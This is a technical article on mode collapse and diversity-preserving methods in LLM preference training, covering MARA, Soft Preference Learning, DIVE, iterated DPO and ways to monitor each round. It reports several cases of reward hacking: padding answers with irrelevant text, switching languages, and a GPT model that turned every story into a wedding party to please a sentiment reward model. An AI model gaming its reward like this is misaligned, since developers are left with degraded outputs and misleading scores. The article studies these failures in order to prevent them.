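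### Where experiments depart from the formula

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training may stop somewhere else. Kirk and colleagues tried β values from 0.01 to 1.0 on the summarisation task and found that higher values gave less varied and generally worse summaries of each post. According to the formula, a higher β should have preserved more variety by keeping the policy closer to the reference, which was the more varied imitation model. The optimum therefore can't explain this result.

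In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training also narrowed the model more than the formula predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, and gave the same reward for either number in the right format. The optimal model would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. With ordinary training, all but one run ended with the model giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favoured, but some apparently settled on 2. This may be because training reinforces whichever correct answer the model happens to sample more often early on. A developer should therefore measure the variety of the trained model's answers and not rely on β to preserve it.

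### MARA: adjusting the rewards of good responses

If the target distribution is too narrow, one remedy is to change the target. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which changes only the rewards:

1. Sample a batch of responses and score them as usual.
2. Set a reward threshold τ above which a response counts as good.
3. Among the good responses, take the one that the reference policy finds likeliest. This is the anchor, *z*.
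4. Replace the reward of every good response *y* with *r*(*z*) + β[log π_ref(*z*) − log π_ref(*y*)].
5. Leave the other rewards unchanged and train on the result.

The adjustment gives a rarer response a bonus that exactly offsets its lower reference probability, so at the optimum all good responses have the same probability as the anchor.

Suppose the reference policy writes a child spirit 88% of the time, a fungus 10% of the time and a garbled text 2% of the time. Their rewards are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.8. The spirit is the anchor, and the method changes the reward of the fungus:

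| β | Spirits and fungi, ordinary optimum | New reward for the fungus | Spirits and fungi with MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% and 24% | 1.12 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% and 99.96% | 0.92 | 50% and 50% |

At the higher β, MARA raises the fungus's reward so that it can catch up. At the lower β, ordinary training would produce almost only fungi, so MARA lowers the fungus's reward. The probability of the garbled text remains negligible in every case.

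In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA learned to write both numbers about equally often while keeping the right format. The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests and tested it on creative prompts:

| Training method | Reward from a second reward model | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
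| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar method) | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and the variety of wording, but embedding distance stayed below that of the untrained model. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so the gain with the usual penalty could be chance, though the gain with the reversed penalty is more convincing.

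These results make sense because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts without considering what kind of text each one is. If a model can write a thousand good texts about spirits and ten about fungi, giving every text the same probability means about 99% of its output will be about spirits. A test on drug discovery fits this explanation. In one task, the model found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 without it. However, it found 59 structurally distinct groups with MARA and 67 without it, a difference within the noise.

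MARA could also encourage longer responses if its bonus is based on a text's total probability, which falls with each extra token. A response that never appears in a batch gets no bonus, so the method still depends on the policy occasionally producing the rare kinds of response.

### Soft Preference Learning: separating two effects of the penalty

Slocum and colleagues change the objective itself. They start from the fact that the KL divergence combines two quantities:

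$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy *H*(π, π_ref) is high when the policy writes texts that are unlikely under the reference, and the entropy *H*(π) is high when the policy spreads its probability over many texts. In the ordinary objective, β weights both equally, so a low β lets the policy depart from the reference but also removes most of the incentive to stay varied.

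Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, written here as η, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \eta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/η) · *e*^(*r*/η), so reward gaps are now divided by η instead of β. If η equals β, this is the ordinary objective again. The following figures use the annotators who split 80% to 20%, with β at 0.1 and a reference policy that writes both responses equally often:

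| η | Share of the majority's response |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary objective) | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% |
| 1 | 80% |

At an η of 1, the model's answers match the annotators' preferences. Slocum and colleagues found that quality suffers at such high values and recommend a middle setting. One of their examples sets η at twice β. With β at 0.1, the model would still give the minority's response only once in a thousand answers.

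The method can also offset typicality bias. With the biased reward, the reference probability is raised to the power (α + β)/η, where α is measured on whole responses. Setting η to α + β makes this power 1, so equally useful responses keep the probability ratio they had in the base model. This requires a good estimate of α and weakens the effect of real differences in usefulness.

Slocum and colleagues compare η/β to a temperature for whole responses. It changes the relative probabilities of complete responses without changing their ranking, whereas an ordinary sampling temperature acts on each token. After DPO, Mistral-7B tended to name the doctor in its two-sentence stories Amelia. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but introduced non-words. Soft Preference Learning with η set to twice β gave similar variety with much less damage to the text.

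*Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on four models, with less favourable results. The method increased diversity in most cases, but on Llama-3.1-8B it gave the least varied outputs of all the methods compared. On both Llama models, quality fell below that of the untrained model.

Their own method maximises entropy while requiring a minimum average reward. In its simplest form, it drops the reference policy, so two responses with equal rewards are equally likely at the optimum, however rare one was before. It produced more varied outputs than standard preference training on all four models. The drawback is that a low reference probability no longer counts against strange texts that the reward model happens to overrate.

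### Rewarding a set of responses

MARA and Soft Preference Learning treat any two different texts as separate responses, even if they differ by one word. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead reward a whole set of responses for being varied. The policy writes *k* responses to a prompt, and an embedding model turns each into a vector of length 1. A matrix *L* contains the similarity of every pair. They measure the set's diversity as the determinant of *L*, which equals the squared volume that the vectors span.

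For two responses with a similarity of *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². It is 0.19 for a spider and a centipede with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.64 for a spider and a fungus with a similarity of 0.6. If a set contains an exact duplicate, the determinant is zero, however different the other responses are.

Training adds the logarithm of this determinant to the rewards. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in practice the researchers add 1 to each diagonal entry first. They then calculate what each response contributes by comparing the set with and without it:

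$$r(x, y_i) + \lambda \log \frac{\det(L + I)}{\det(L_{-i} + I)}$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix of the matching size, *L*₋ᵢ is the similarity matrix without response *i*, and λ sets the weight on diversity. Suppose the set has two identical spirits and a fungus that has nothing in common with them. The determinant is 6 for the full set, 3 without the fungus, and 4 without one of the spirits. With λ at 1, the fungus gets a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, and each spirit gets log 1.5, or 0.41. If later sets contain more fungi, the bonus for a fungus falls.

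A test shows why the researchers prefer the determinant to the average distance between responses. They trained a model to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers. Without a diversity reward, it kept recommending the same city. With a reward for average distance, which favours extremes, it mostly named two cities. With a reward based on the determinant, it named the widest range of cities.

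The method also did fairly well on general instructions, where a reward model rated the answers:

| Training | Share of different four-word sequences | Average rating | Best rating of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Determinant, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| Determinant, λ = 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |

A moderate weight improved both variety and quality, while a higher one reduced the quality of a typical answer. On school mathematics problems, the method raised the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts from 87.9% to 91.2%. A simpler method that rewards token-level entropy reached 92.6% but lowered quality on general instructions.

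A set-level reward also gives the policy something new to exploit. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer to a mathematics problem, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text to make its responses look different from one another, so they switched to a reward model that judges the whole response.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) addresses this problem with a method called MODA. Training attaches a numbered mode token to each request, and one shared policy learns to answer differently for each number. The model can therefore produce a wide range of answers overall even if its answers for any one number are similar. A response earns a diversity reward only if its quality passes a threshold, which a frozen copy of the reference policy sets for each prompt. This prevents the model from gaining reward by switching languages or padding its answers. The paper reports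 gains over the base model of 29.1% in embedding diversity and 22.4% in general capability, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mode tokens from that of further training.

### When narrowing is the right result

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* describes the collapse as the natural result of solving the stated problem correctly. This narrowing is useful when only one answer is right. If 20% of annotators misjudge a factual question, a model that matched their preferences would give the wrong answer one time in five. A model trained on the same labels with the ordinary objective would almost always give the right answer, much like a majority vote.

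Slocum and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF and note that raters disagree on 37% of its comparisons, and that much of the disagreement is probably random error. They suggest that this error is one reason quality falls when the entropy weight is high.

But annotators can also split 80% to 20% because they have different tastes. The labels and the reward gap are then the same as for a factual question with some careless annotators. No value of β or η is right for both prompts, and the comparisons alone don't show which case applies. Developers need to add that information, for example by identifying prompts with several acceptable answers and using a diversity method only on those. Asking annotators whether both responses are acceptable, as well as which is better, would also help.

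Verbalized sampling can recover some variety after training, which may be enough for a user who occasionally wants ideas. It helps less when a developer samples the next candidate set with ordinary prompts, because each round of training can then narrow the model further.

### What data selection can fix

Better candidates can supply missing comparisons, which no change to the objective can do. Careful selection can also keep length or the source model from serving as a proxy for quality.

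Typicality bias is harder to remove this way. A developer could pair only responses that the base model finds equally likely, so that familiarity can't influence the label. But the data would then contain no information about the weight of familiarity, and the trained model could still favour common text for other reasons. A more direct correction would be to estimate α on pairs of equal quality and subtract the bias from the reward, but none of the experiments above tested this.

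Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change the optimum. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the effects of typicality bias and of the preference objective persist however much preference data a developer collects.

Selection can change the optimum if it changes which response wins, as it does in DivPO and ReDiPO. Suppose the reference policy writes nine spirits for every fungus and β is 0.1. By the log-ratio formula, the two become equally likely when the fungus's reward is higher by 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, which means the fungus wins about 55% of its comparisons with spirits. If the selection rule makes the fungus win every time, the implied reward gap has no upper limit, and training to the optimum would replace the spirits with fungi. ReDiPO's models probably avoid this because training stops long before that point. A developer who trains for longer should include some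 pairs in which the common response wins.

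## Keeping diversity over repeated rounds

Many developers run several rounds of preference training and use the model from each round as the reference policy for the next. The KL penalty then limits how far the model moves within one round, but not how far it moves in total.

### A small preference over five rounds

Suppose a model writes blind spiders and fungi equally often, and annotators like spiders very slightly more. The reward gap is 0.1 and β is 0.1, so by the log-ratio formula, one round multiplies the odds of a spider over a fungus by *e*, or 2.72. The next round starts from the new odds and multiplies them again. After *t* rounds, the policy is

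$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,t\, r(y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the model before any of this training. Five rounds at a β of 0.1 therefore have the same optimum as a single round at 0.02.

| After round | Fungi, new reference each round | Fungi, fixed reference | Next sets of four with a fungus (new reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 71% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 40% |
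| 3 | 4.7% | 27% | 18% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 27% | 3% |

The example treats each kind of monster as one response and assumes that training reaches the optimum in every round and that the reward gap never changes. Real training usually stops before the optimum, which would slow the loss of diversity. The formula also leaves out the effect on annotation. By the fifth round, only 7% of candidate sets contain a fungus (last column), so annotators have few chances to correct a reward that was wrong from the start.

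The reward may also drift if developers retrain the reward model on each round's outputs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that the policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots and the resulting feedback can reinforce the errors.

The example also relies on the Bradley-Terry model, under which the optimum can be the same whichever responses annotators compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*. They mainly study identity preference optimization, a relative of DPO that scores a response by its average chance of beating the sampled alternatives. If people prefer fungi to spiders, spiders to ghosts and ghosts to fungi, comparisons from a model that mostly writes spiders will favour fungi, and once it mostly writes fungi, they will favour ghosts. Chen and colleagues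 prove that repeated rounds can then oscillate without settling. When preferences have a consistent order, aggressive updates on the model's own samples can instead drive the model to an extreme policy.

Better candidates can speed this up. Two good monsters with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 win 99.3% and 98.9% of the time against garbled texts with a reward of −4, so their average scores hardly differ. If the candidates are only these two monsters, in equal numbers, their average scores are 56% and 44%. This gap is almost thirty times as large, so the next policy favors the better monster much more strongly.

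### What a fixed reference changes

If π₀ remains the reference in every round, the optimum doesn't change, and the share of fungi stays at 27%. A fixed reference also limits the effect of bad labels. Suppose the labels in round two overstate the gap as 0.3. With a new reference each round, that mistake stays in the model, and the share of fungi after five rounds is 0.09% instead of 0.7%. With a fixed reference, correct labels in round three bring the optimal share back to 27%. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues more generally that once noisy preferences have biased a policy, using it as the next reference carries the bias into the next objective.

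Developers have a reason to change the reference anyway. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) points out that the DPO loss can saturate when the policy has moved far from a fixed reference. For example, with β at 0.1 and two 200-token responses, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.007 if earlier training has already raised the chosen response over the rejected one by 0.25 per token in log-probability, relative to the reference. The model then learns very little from the pair, even if it contains something new.

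In the example, the final share of fungi depends more on how many times the reference changes than on the number of rounds. A developer who changes it once in five rounds ends with 12% fungi. A developer who changes it every round can instead raise β to 0.5, which brings the fungi back to 27% after five rounds, but each round then has less effect on everything else the developer wants to teach.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) used DPO to give Qwen3-4B-Instruct a trait such as superstitious optimism. In each later cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When every cycle continued from the previous model, which also served as the reference, the optimism grew or held steady in most settings and became extreme in some runs. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits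 mostly didn't grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the growth stopped after the second cycle.

This fits the calculation, but the starting weights and the reference changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The labels also always favoured the newer model, which real annotators would not do.

Roe and colleagues found that, contrary to the simple picture of collapse, the model at first spread its probability more widely over possible continuations as the trait grew. The spread fell in the runs where the text became much less coherent. A model can evidently move towards one attitude while its responses become less predictable, so a measure of randomness alone could miss the loss of diversity.

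### Models that train on what people pick

A similar loop, called a self-consuming loop, arises without preference pairs when a model trains on outputs that people have selected from an earlier version. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies this loop with image generators in mind, where users often see four pictures and pick one. In the paper's setup, users pick one of *K* outputs according to an extended Bradley-Terry formula, and the next generator learns to reproduce the picks.

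If *K* is very large, each round multiplies each output's probability by *e*^*r*, up to rescaling. After *t* rounds, the result matches one run of reward-based preference training with a β of 1/*t*. This compounding is slower than in the DPO example, since ten rounds of picking would shift the spiders and fungi as far as one DPO round at a β of 0.1. A small *K* slows the compounding further, because no output can become more than *K* times as likely in one round.

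The loop stops changing only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to one another, so the theory predicts a collapse onto the best kind or kinds of output, though exact ties are probably rare in practice. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and selected its outputs by how confidently a classifier recognised them. The rule didn't explicitly favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal over ten rounds.

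Adding original data in every round prevents this. When two thirds of the training data were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the original data, but it applies only if the picked outputs make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, which is a quarter when there are four candidates.

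In the monster example, suppose selection alone would again multiply the odds by 2.72 per round, but half of each round's training texts come from the original model. If the new model copies this mixture exactly, the share of fungi falls to 38%, then to 34%, and settles near 33%.

People's preferences may also change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting users' preferences drift towards the model's current output. Training only on picked outputs can then lock in whichever kind has a large enough initial advantage. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, the model moved towards cats. In both cases, the classes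 stayed close to balanced when 90% of the training pictures in each round were real.

The theory guarantees a single stable outcome only if picked pictures make up less than about one in ten billion of the training data, given the constants in the proof and the selection strength in these experiments. The experiment was stable at one in ten, so the guarantee gives little help in choosing a real mixture.

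Wei and colleagues tested which original data to add so that each of four classes would keep at least 8% of the output. Real pictures spread evenly over all ten classes were not enough when they made up half of the training set, but were enough at 80%. A mixture designed to protect the four classes was enough at 33%, for about two thirds of the cost. By analogy, a developer should add back the kinds of response that are disappearing rather than a random sample of old data.

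Using several models makes the outcome harder to predict. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's outputs. The system still settles if both use enough real data. But in a simulation with strong coupling, giving one model more human-picked data made the other match its own users' preferences less well. In this kind of theory, more human selection improves a single model's alignment with its users.

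### How STaR, GRPO and DPO treat equally good answers

In the monster example, one kind had a higher reward, but in mathematics and programming many solutions are correct, and a program can give them all the same reward. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, study how the variety among correct solutions changes as training continues. They compare GRPO and DPO with STaR, a method in which the model writes solutions and learns to imitate those with the right answer.

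Let *p*_a and *p*_b be the probabilities of two correct solutions, with *a* the more common, and let ρ be the total probability of all correct solutions. Their equations follow the log-ratio log(*p*_a/*p*_b) over time:

| Method | Change in the log-ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | (*p*_a − *p*_b)/ρ | The common solution takes over |
| GRPO | 0 on average | The ratio drifts at random |
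| DPO | Negative while *a* is more common | The two become equally likely |

With STaR, a solution that the model writes more often also appears more often among the examples to imitate, so the model comes to favor it even more. GRPO reinforces common and rare correct solutions equally, but each training batch contains a random sample, so a solution that happens to be missing from several batches can become permanently less likely. In the equations for DPO, rarer correct solutions get stronger reinforcement.

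A simulation tested this with twelve possible solutions, eight of them correct and belonging to three strategies. STaR settled on one solution almost immediately. GRPO typically settled after about 4,700 steps with batches of 16, but had not settled after 5,000 steps with batches of 64. DPO kept all three strategies. The simulation confirms the equations but is weak evidence about language models, which have far more than twelve possible solutions, all sharing parameters.

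The result for STaR also conflicts with the theory of picked outputs, in which equally good outputs keep their proportions. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the new model reproduces the frequencies of the selected samples exactly, whereas in the STaR equations a solution's growth rate increases with its frequency, so training favors solutions that are already common. Which assumption is closer to a real training run probably depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

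The result for DPO covers only individual texts. As with MARA, when all good texts are equally likely, a strategy that the model can write in more versions is still more likely overall. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore propose a penalty for putting probability on similar correct solutions. In the simulation, the penalty preserved all three strategies and left almost no incorrect solutions, but only when it was small compared with the reward for being correct.

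### DIVE: six rounds on mathematics problems

*DIVE* provides a direct test of repeated DPO with a new reference each round. The researchers first taught Mistral-7B to imitate worked solutions. They did this separately for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a harder collection. Each then went through up to six rounds:

1. Sample 10 or 50 solutions per training question from the current model at a temperature of 0.7.
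2. Sort them into correct and incorrect by comparing the final answer with the known one.
3. Form up to five pairs per question, each with a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.
4. Train the current model on the pairs, with that same model as the reference. Half of the loss is DPO, and the other half is imitation of the chosen solutions.

In this plain loop, the variety of solutions fell steadily, and it fell faster with 50 samples per question than with 10. More samples may have sped up the decline because they allow more pairs. A model that usually solves a question may write only one wrong solution in ten attempts but several in fifty, so the loop trains more on easy questions. Those questions also lost the most variety, with correct solutions becoming 44% less varied for the easiest questions and 20% less varied for the hardest.

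The remedy changes step 3. The researchers first pool the solutions from all earlier rounds with the new ones. They then remove outliers with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits the data at random and flags points that only a few splits separate from the rest. Finally, they select solutions greedily, starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the solution that makes the selected set most diverse. When they didn't remove outliers, selecting for diversity hurt accuracy, perhaps because it favoured strange, low-quality solutions.

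The table compares the plain loop with the full method at 50 samples per question. Variety is for correct solutions:

| Measure | GSM8K, plain | GSM8K, *DIVE* | MATH, plain | MATH, *DIVE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.309 | 0.448 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Embedding distance | 0.106 | 0.152 | 0.228 | 0.273 |
| Correct in one attempt | 71.8% | 72.2% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Solved at least once in 50 attempts | 97.5% | 97.2% | 60.6% | 58.6% |

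These gains in variety of 13% to 45%, together with gains of 11% to 33% for incorrect solutions, match the range of 10% to 45% in the abstract. They depend on the comparison with 50 samples, where the plain loop did worst. With 10 samples, the gain for correct solutions was 15% to 19% on GSM8K but only about 3% on MATH. The figures also come from each method's most accurate round, which may differ between the two, although *DIVE* was ahead in every round.

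Most of the gain came from selection. On GSM8K with 50 samples, greedy selection without the old solutions reached 0.440 in distinct n-grams, while pooling without selection reached 0.348. Pooling helped when combined with selection. The researchers compared a pool that grew by 10 solutions per question each round with fresh samples that rose from 10 to 60 per question in steps of 10. The pool needed 60 solutions per question in total, and the fresh samples needed 210. The pool still gave more varied models, so diversity lost in early rounds seems hard to regain by sampling more later.

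The extra variety barely changed accuracy in one attempt, but it also didn't help the model solve more problems. On MATH, the share solved at least once in 50 attempts fell by two points, even though different strategies ought to help over many attempts. The researchers selected for the same kinds of measure that they report, but variety also rose on measures they hadn't selected for, including the number of different equation sequences on GSM8K. Some of the new variety was therefore in the mathematics and not only the wording. It is still unclear whether the method works for assistant prompts without a checkable answer.

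The equations for DPO predict that correct solutions should become equally likely, but variety among correct solutions fell in the experiment's plain loop. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because half of the loss was imitation, which behaves more like STaR.

### A pool of old responses or an archive

The pool in *DIVE* resembles a quality-diversity archive because both keep responses that the current model may no longer write. If a developer samples ten monsters in each of the five rounds of the compounding example, the fifth round yields an average of 0.2 fungi, while the pool of all fifty monsters contains an average of 9.5.

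| | Pool | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Every response | The best response in each cell |
| Needs in advance | A distance between responses | A descriptor and a quality score |
| Size | Grows every round | Limited by the number of cells |
| Rare kinds | May look like outliers | Keep their own cell |
| Missing kinds | Stay missing | Show up as empty cells |

The most important difference is probably how each method treats rare kinds. If only one of fifty pooled monsters is a fungus, an outlier filter may remove it even though the developer wanted to keep it, whereas an archive would keep it. A developer can also see from the archive's empty cells what to ask for next, while a pool contains only what the loop has already produced.

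An archive compares responses from different rounds, so a developer who retrains the reward model has to score everything in the archive again. It also discards how often each kind of response occurs, which a developer needs to know when the target is a certain share for each kind. A reasonable combination is to store every response, build the archive from them, and rebuild it whenever the descriptor or the reward model changes. Researchers don't seem to have compared a pool with an archive over repeated preference rounds.

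Both approaches reuse responses from earlier rounds, which the current model might write differently or not at all. With a new reference model each round, DPO initially gives old and new pairs the same weight, so an old preferred response can still bring back a kind of response the model has stopped writing. An old rejected response is less useful if the model has already stopped making that mistake. Annotators' preferences may also have changed since they labelled the old pairs, so a sample of those pairs needs new labels.

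Old responses can also help as rejected ones. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge their own candidates. Over four rounds of training on these judgments, the score gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank to a ninth of its original size, because the rejected responses improved along with the chosen ones. The paper's method uses the initial model's worst response as the rejected one whenever it scores below the current model's worst. It also trains a temporary next model to provide better chosen responses. After two rounds of this method, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training, which used similar computation.

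A higher win rate doesn't show that the model kept more kinds of answer. The chosen response in pairs like these is also usually newer, so the label is easy to predict from the source. *More is Less* found that such pairs can teach a model style instead of safety. When old responses are used to restore diversity, some should therefore be chosen and others rejected.

### When ranking accuracy hides a collapse

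A model can rank unseen pairs of responses correctly, which is how developers often check preference training, and still write very bad responses. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank four responses to driving situations by how severe their consequences would be. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the best response first 99.5% of the time, but when asked to write its own response, it almost always repeated the fragment "textt".

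As with Bradley-Terry rewards, lowering the scores of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount leaves a ranking loss unchanged. Li and colleagues found that training shifted the model's final internal representation in nearly the same direction for all prompts and responses. In four runs, this shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), but changed the difference between them by at most 2.7 on average. It also raised the probability of one token until that token was more likely than any sensible continuation.

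The researchers tested whether the shift caused the collapse. When they added the shift to an untrained copy of the base model, the copy collapsed too, while random shifts of the same size had no such effect. When they subtracted half of the shift's effect on the collapsed model's output, the share of degenerate responses on 60 prompts fell from 100% to 0%.

Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed under this ranking loss within six times the basic amount of training. Ordinary DPO was much safer. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. The margin is roughly how far the chosen response must lead, per token, before the loss nearly stops pushing. SimPO is a variant of DPO that has no reference policy and averages the log-probability over tokens:

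| Training | Margin in nats | Repetitive or nearly empty | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 42 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO | 2.4 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all weights, three times as long | 2.4 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 0.3 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, three times as long | 0.3 | 1% | 66% |

A reward model made the comparisons in the last column. Counting repetitions isn't enough either. In the second row, SimPO's responses were rarely repetitive, but they had turned into strings of unrelated words. Across 17 runs on this dataset, models that ranked unseen pairs better tended to write worse responses (rank correlation −0.78).

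Most of these runs started from base models, and the starting point matters. When SimPO started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, no single token came to dominate, although training for three times as long as usual still made the responses worse. The DPO runs also kept one frozen reference. Replacing the reference each round resets the margin to zero, so five rounds could in principle move the model five times as far as one. Li and colleagues didn't test this, so their DPO results may not carry over to such a loop.

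Smaller losses can go unnoticed in the same way. A model that writes fungi 0.7% of the time may still rank a good fungus above a bad one in every test pair, so finding out which kinds it still writes requires looking at its own responses.

### Monitoring each round

A developer can catch most of these problems by repeating the same measurement before training and after every round:

1. **Fix the prompts.** Set aside about 200 prompts that never enter training. Most should allow several good answers. Keep a smaller group with one right answer separate, because narrowing there is welcome.
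2. **Fix the sampling.** Draw 32 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, with the same instructions and length limit every time. A mode with a 10% share then has a 97% chance of appearing.
3. **Fix the judge.** Use the same version of the embedding model, the classifier and the quality threshold in every round. If one has to change, measure the stored responses from earlier rounds again.
4. **Measure several things.** Record the minimum set of measures described earlier, with the effective number taken over the good modes. Count repetitive and garbled responses too.
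5. **Estimate the noise.** Sample the starting model twice. If the two samples differ by nearly as much as a planned threshold, add prompts.
6. **Compare with the starting model and with the previous round.** A loss of 8% per round may look harmless each time, but after five rounds it adds up to 34%.

Wording and meaning need separate measures here too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, a measure of distinct wording stayed stable or rose while variety in meaning fell. The study also supports measuring after every training stage, because a developer who measures only the final model would not know which stage to change. Two models went through the same three stages, but one lost most of its variety during imitation training and the other during DPO.

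A developer with access to the model's weights can also track the probability of a fixed set of good but rare responses. In the compounding example, the log-odds of a fungus fall by exactly 1 per round, so the trend is visible long before fungi disappear from the samples. For the token collapse in *ECHO*, the shared shift can be an early sign. In seven of nine models, the token that later took over was among the eight that the shift raised most, up to 1,200 training steps in advance. The researchers found this by analyzing completed runs and have not yet used it to stop a run.

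None of the experiments above establishes when to intervene. These thresholds are reasonable starting values, to adjust once the noise is known:

| Signal | Change the next round | Return to the last good model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of good modes, compared with the start | 10% lower | 25% lower |
| Good modes that had at least a 10% share and no longer appear | 5% of them | 15% of them |
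| Responses that pass the quality threshold | 2 points lower | 5 points lower |
| Repetitive or garbled responses | Any clear rise | 1 point higher |

If the loss is small, the developer can add missing kinds from the archive, ask for them by name, raise β or keep the same reference for another round. If it is large, it is better to go back to an earlier model and change the data or the objective than to sample more from the narrowed model. In the compounding example, the effective number of modes falls from 2 to 1.79 after the first round and to 1.44 after the second. The developer would make a change after the first drop and return to the earlier model after the second, while fungi still made up 12% of the newer model's answers.

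## Using diverse responses to find reward-model errors

A reward model has a blind spot if it scores some kind of response much too high or much too low. Developers often discover a blind spot only after a policy has exploited it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) retells a case from OpenAI, where a team accidentally overtrained a GPT model against a reward model for positive sentiment. The reward model scored descriptions of wedding parties unusually high, and the trained model steered every story that people tried into a wedding party. This training run would not have revealed whether the reward model also overrated birthdays or lottery wins.

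This suggests the hypothesis that searching for different kinds of high-scoring response finds several errors, while searching for the single highest score finds the same one repeatedly. MAP-Elites, the archive search described earlier, needs little change to do this. Each cell keeps the response with the largest proven error instead of the best response, so one cell might hold the most overrated animal monster and another the most overrated fungus.

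### What makes a high score an error

To tell whether a high score is deserved or an error, a developer needs a way to judge the response that is more reliable than the reward model. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but people have to judge whether the reward model misranked two descriptions of a monster, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement.

An option that takes fewer resources is to look for responses on which two reward models disagree. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested how well such disagreement predicts quality. They trained two reward models on the same data in different orders and used a third, stronger model to judge quality. For ordinary responses, the size of the disagreement was almost unrelated to quality (correlation −0.05). For responses from a policy trained to make the two models disagree,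 the correlation was −0.70. Very large disagreements are therefore worth investigating, but small ones are a poor guide to quality.

Disagreement also can't reveal an error that both models share. This matters because a reward model usually starts from a language model and keeps some of its leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama leaned towards words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma leaned towards words about communion, such as friendship. More preference data reduced this gap, but in one type of reward model it was still large after more than 630,000 preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports several kinds of bias that persist in five strong reward models. Comparing two reward models built on different base models should therefore be a better test than comparing two that differ only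 in the order of their training data.

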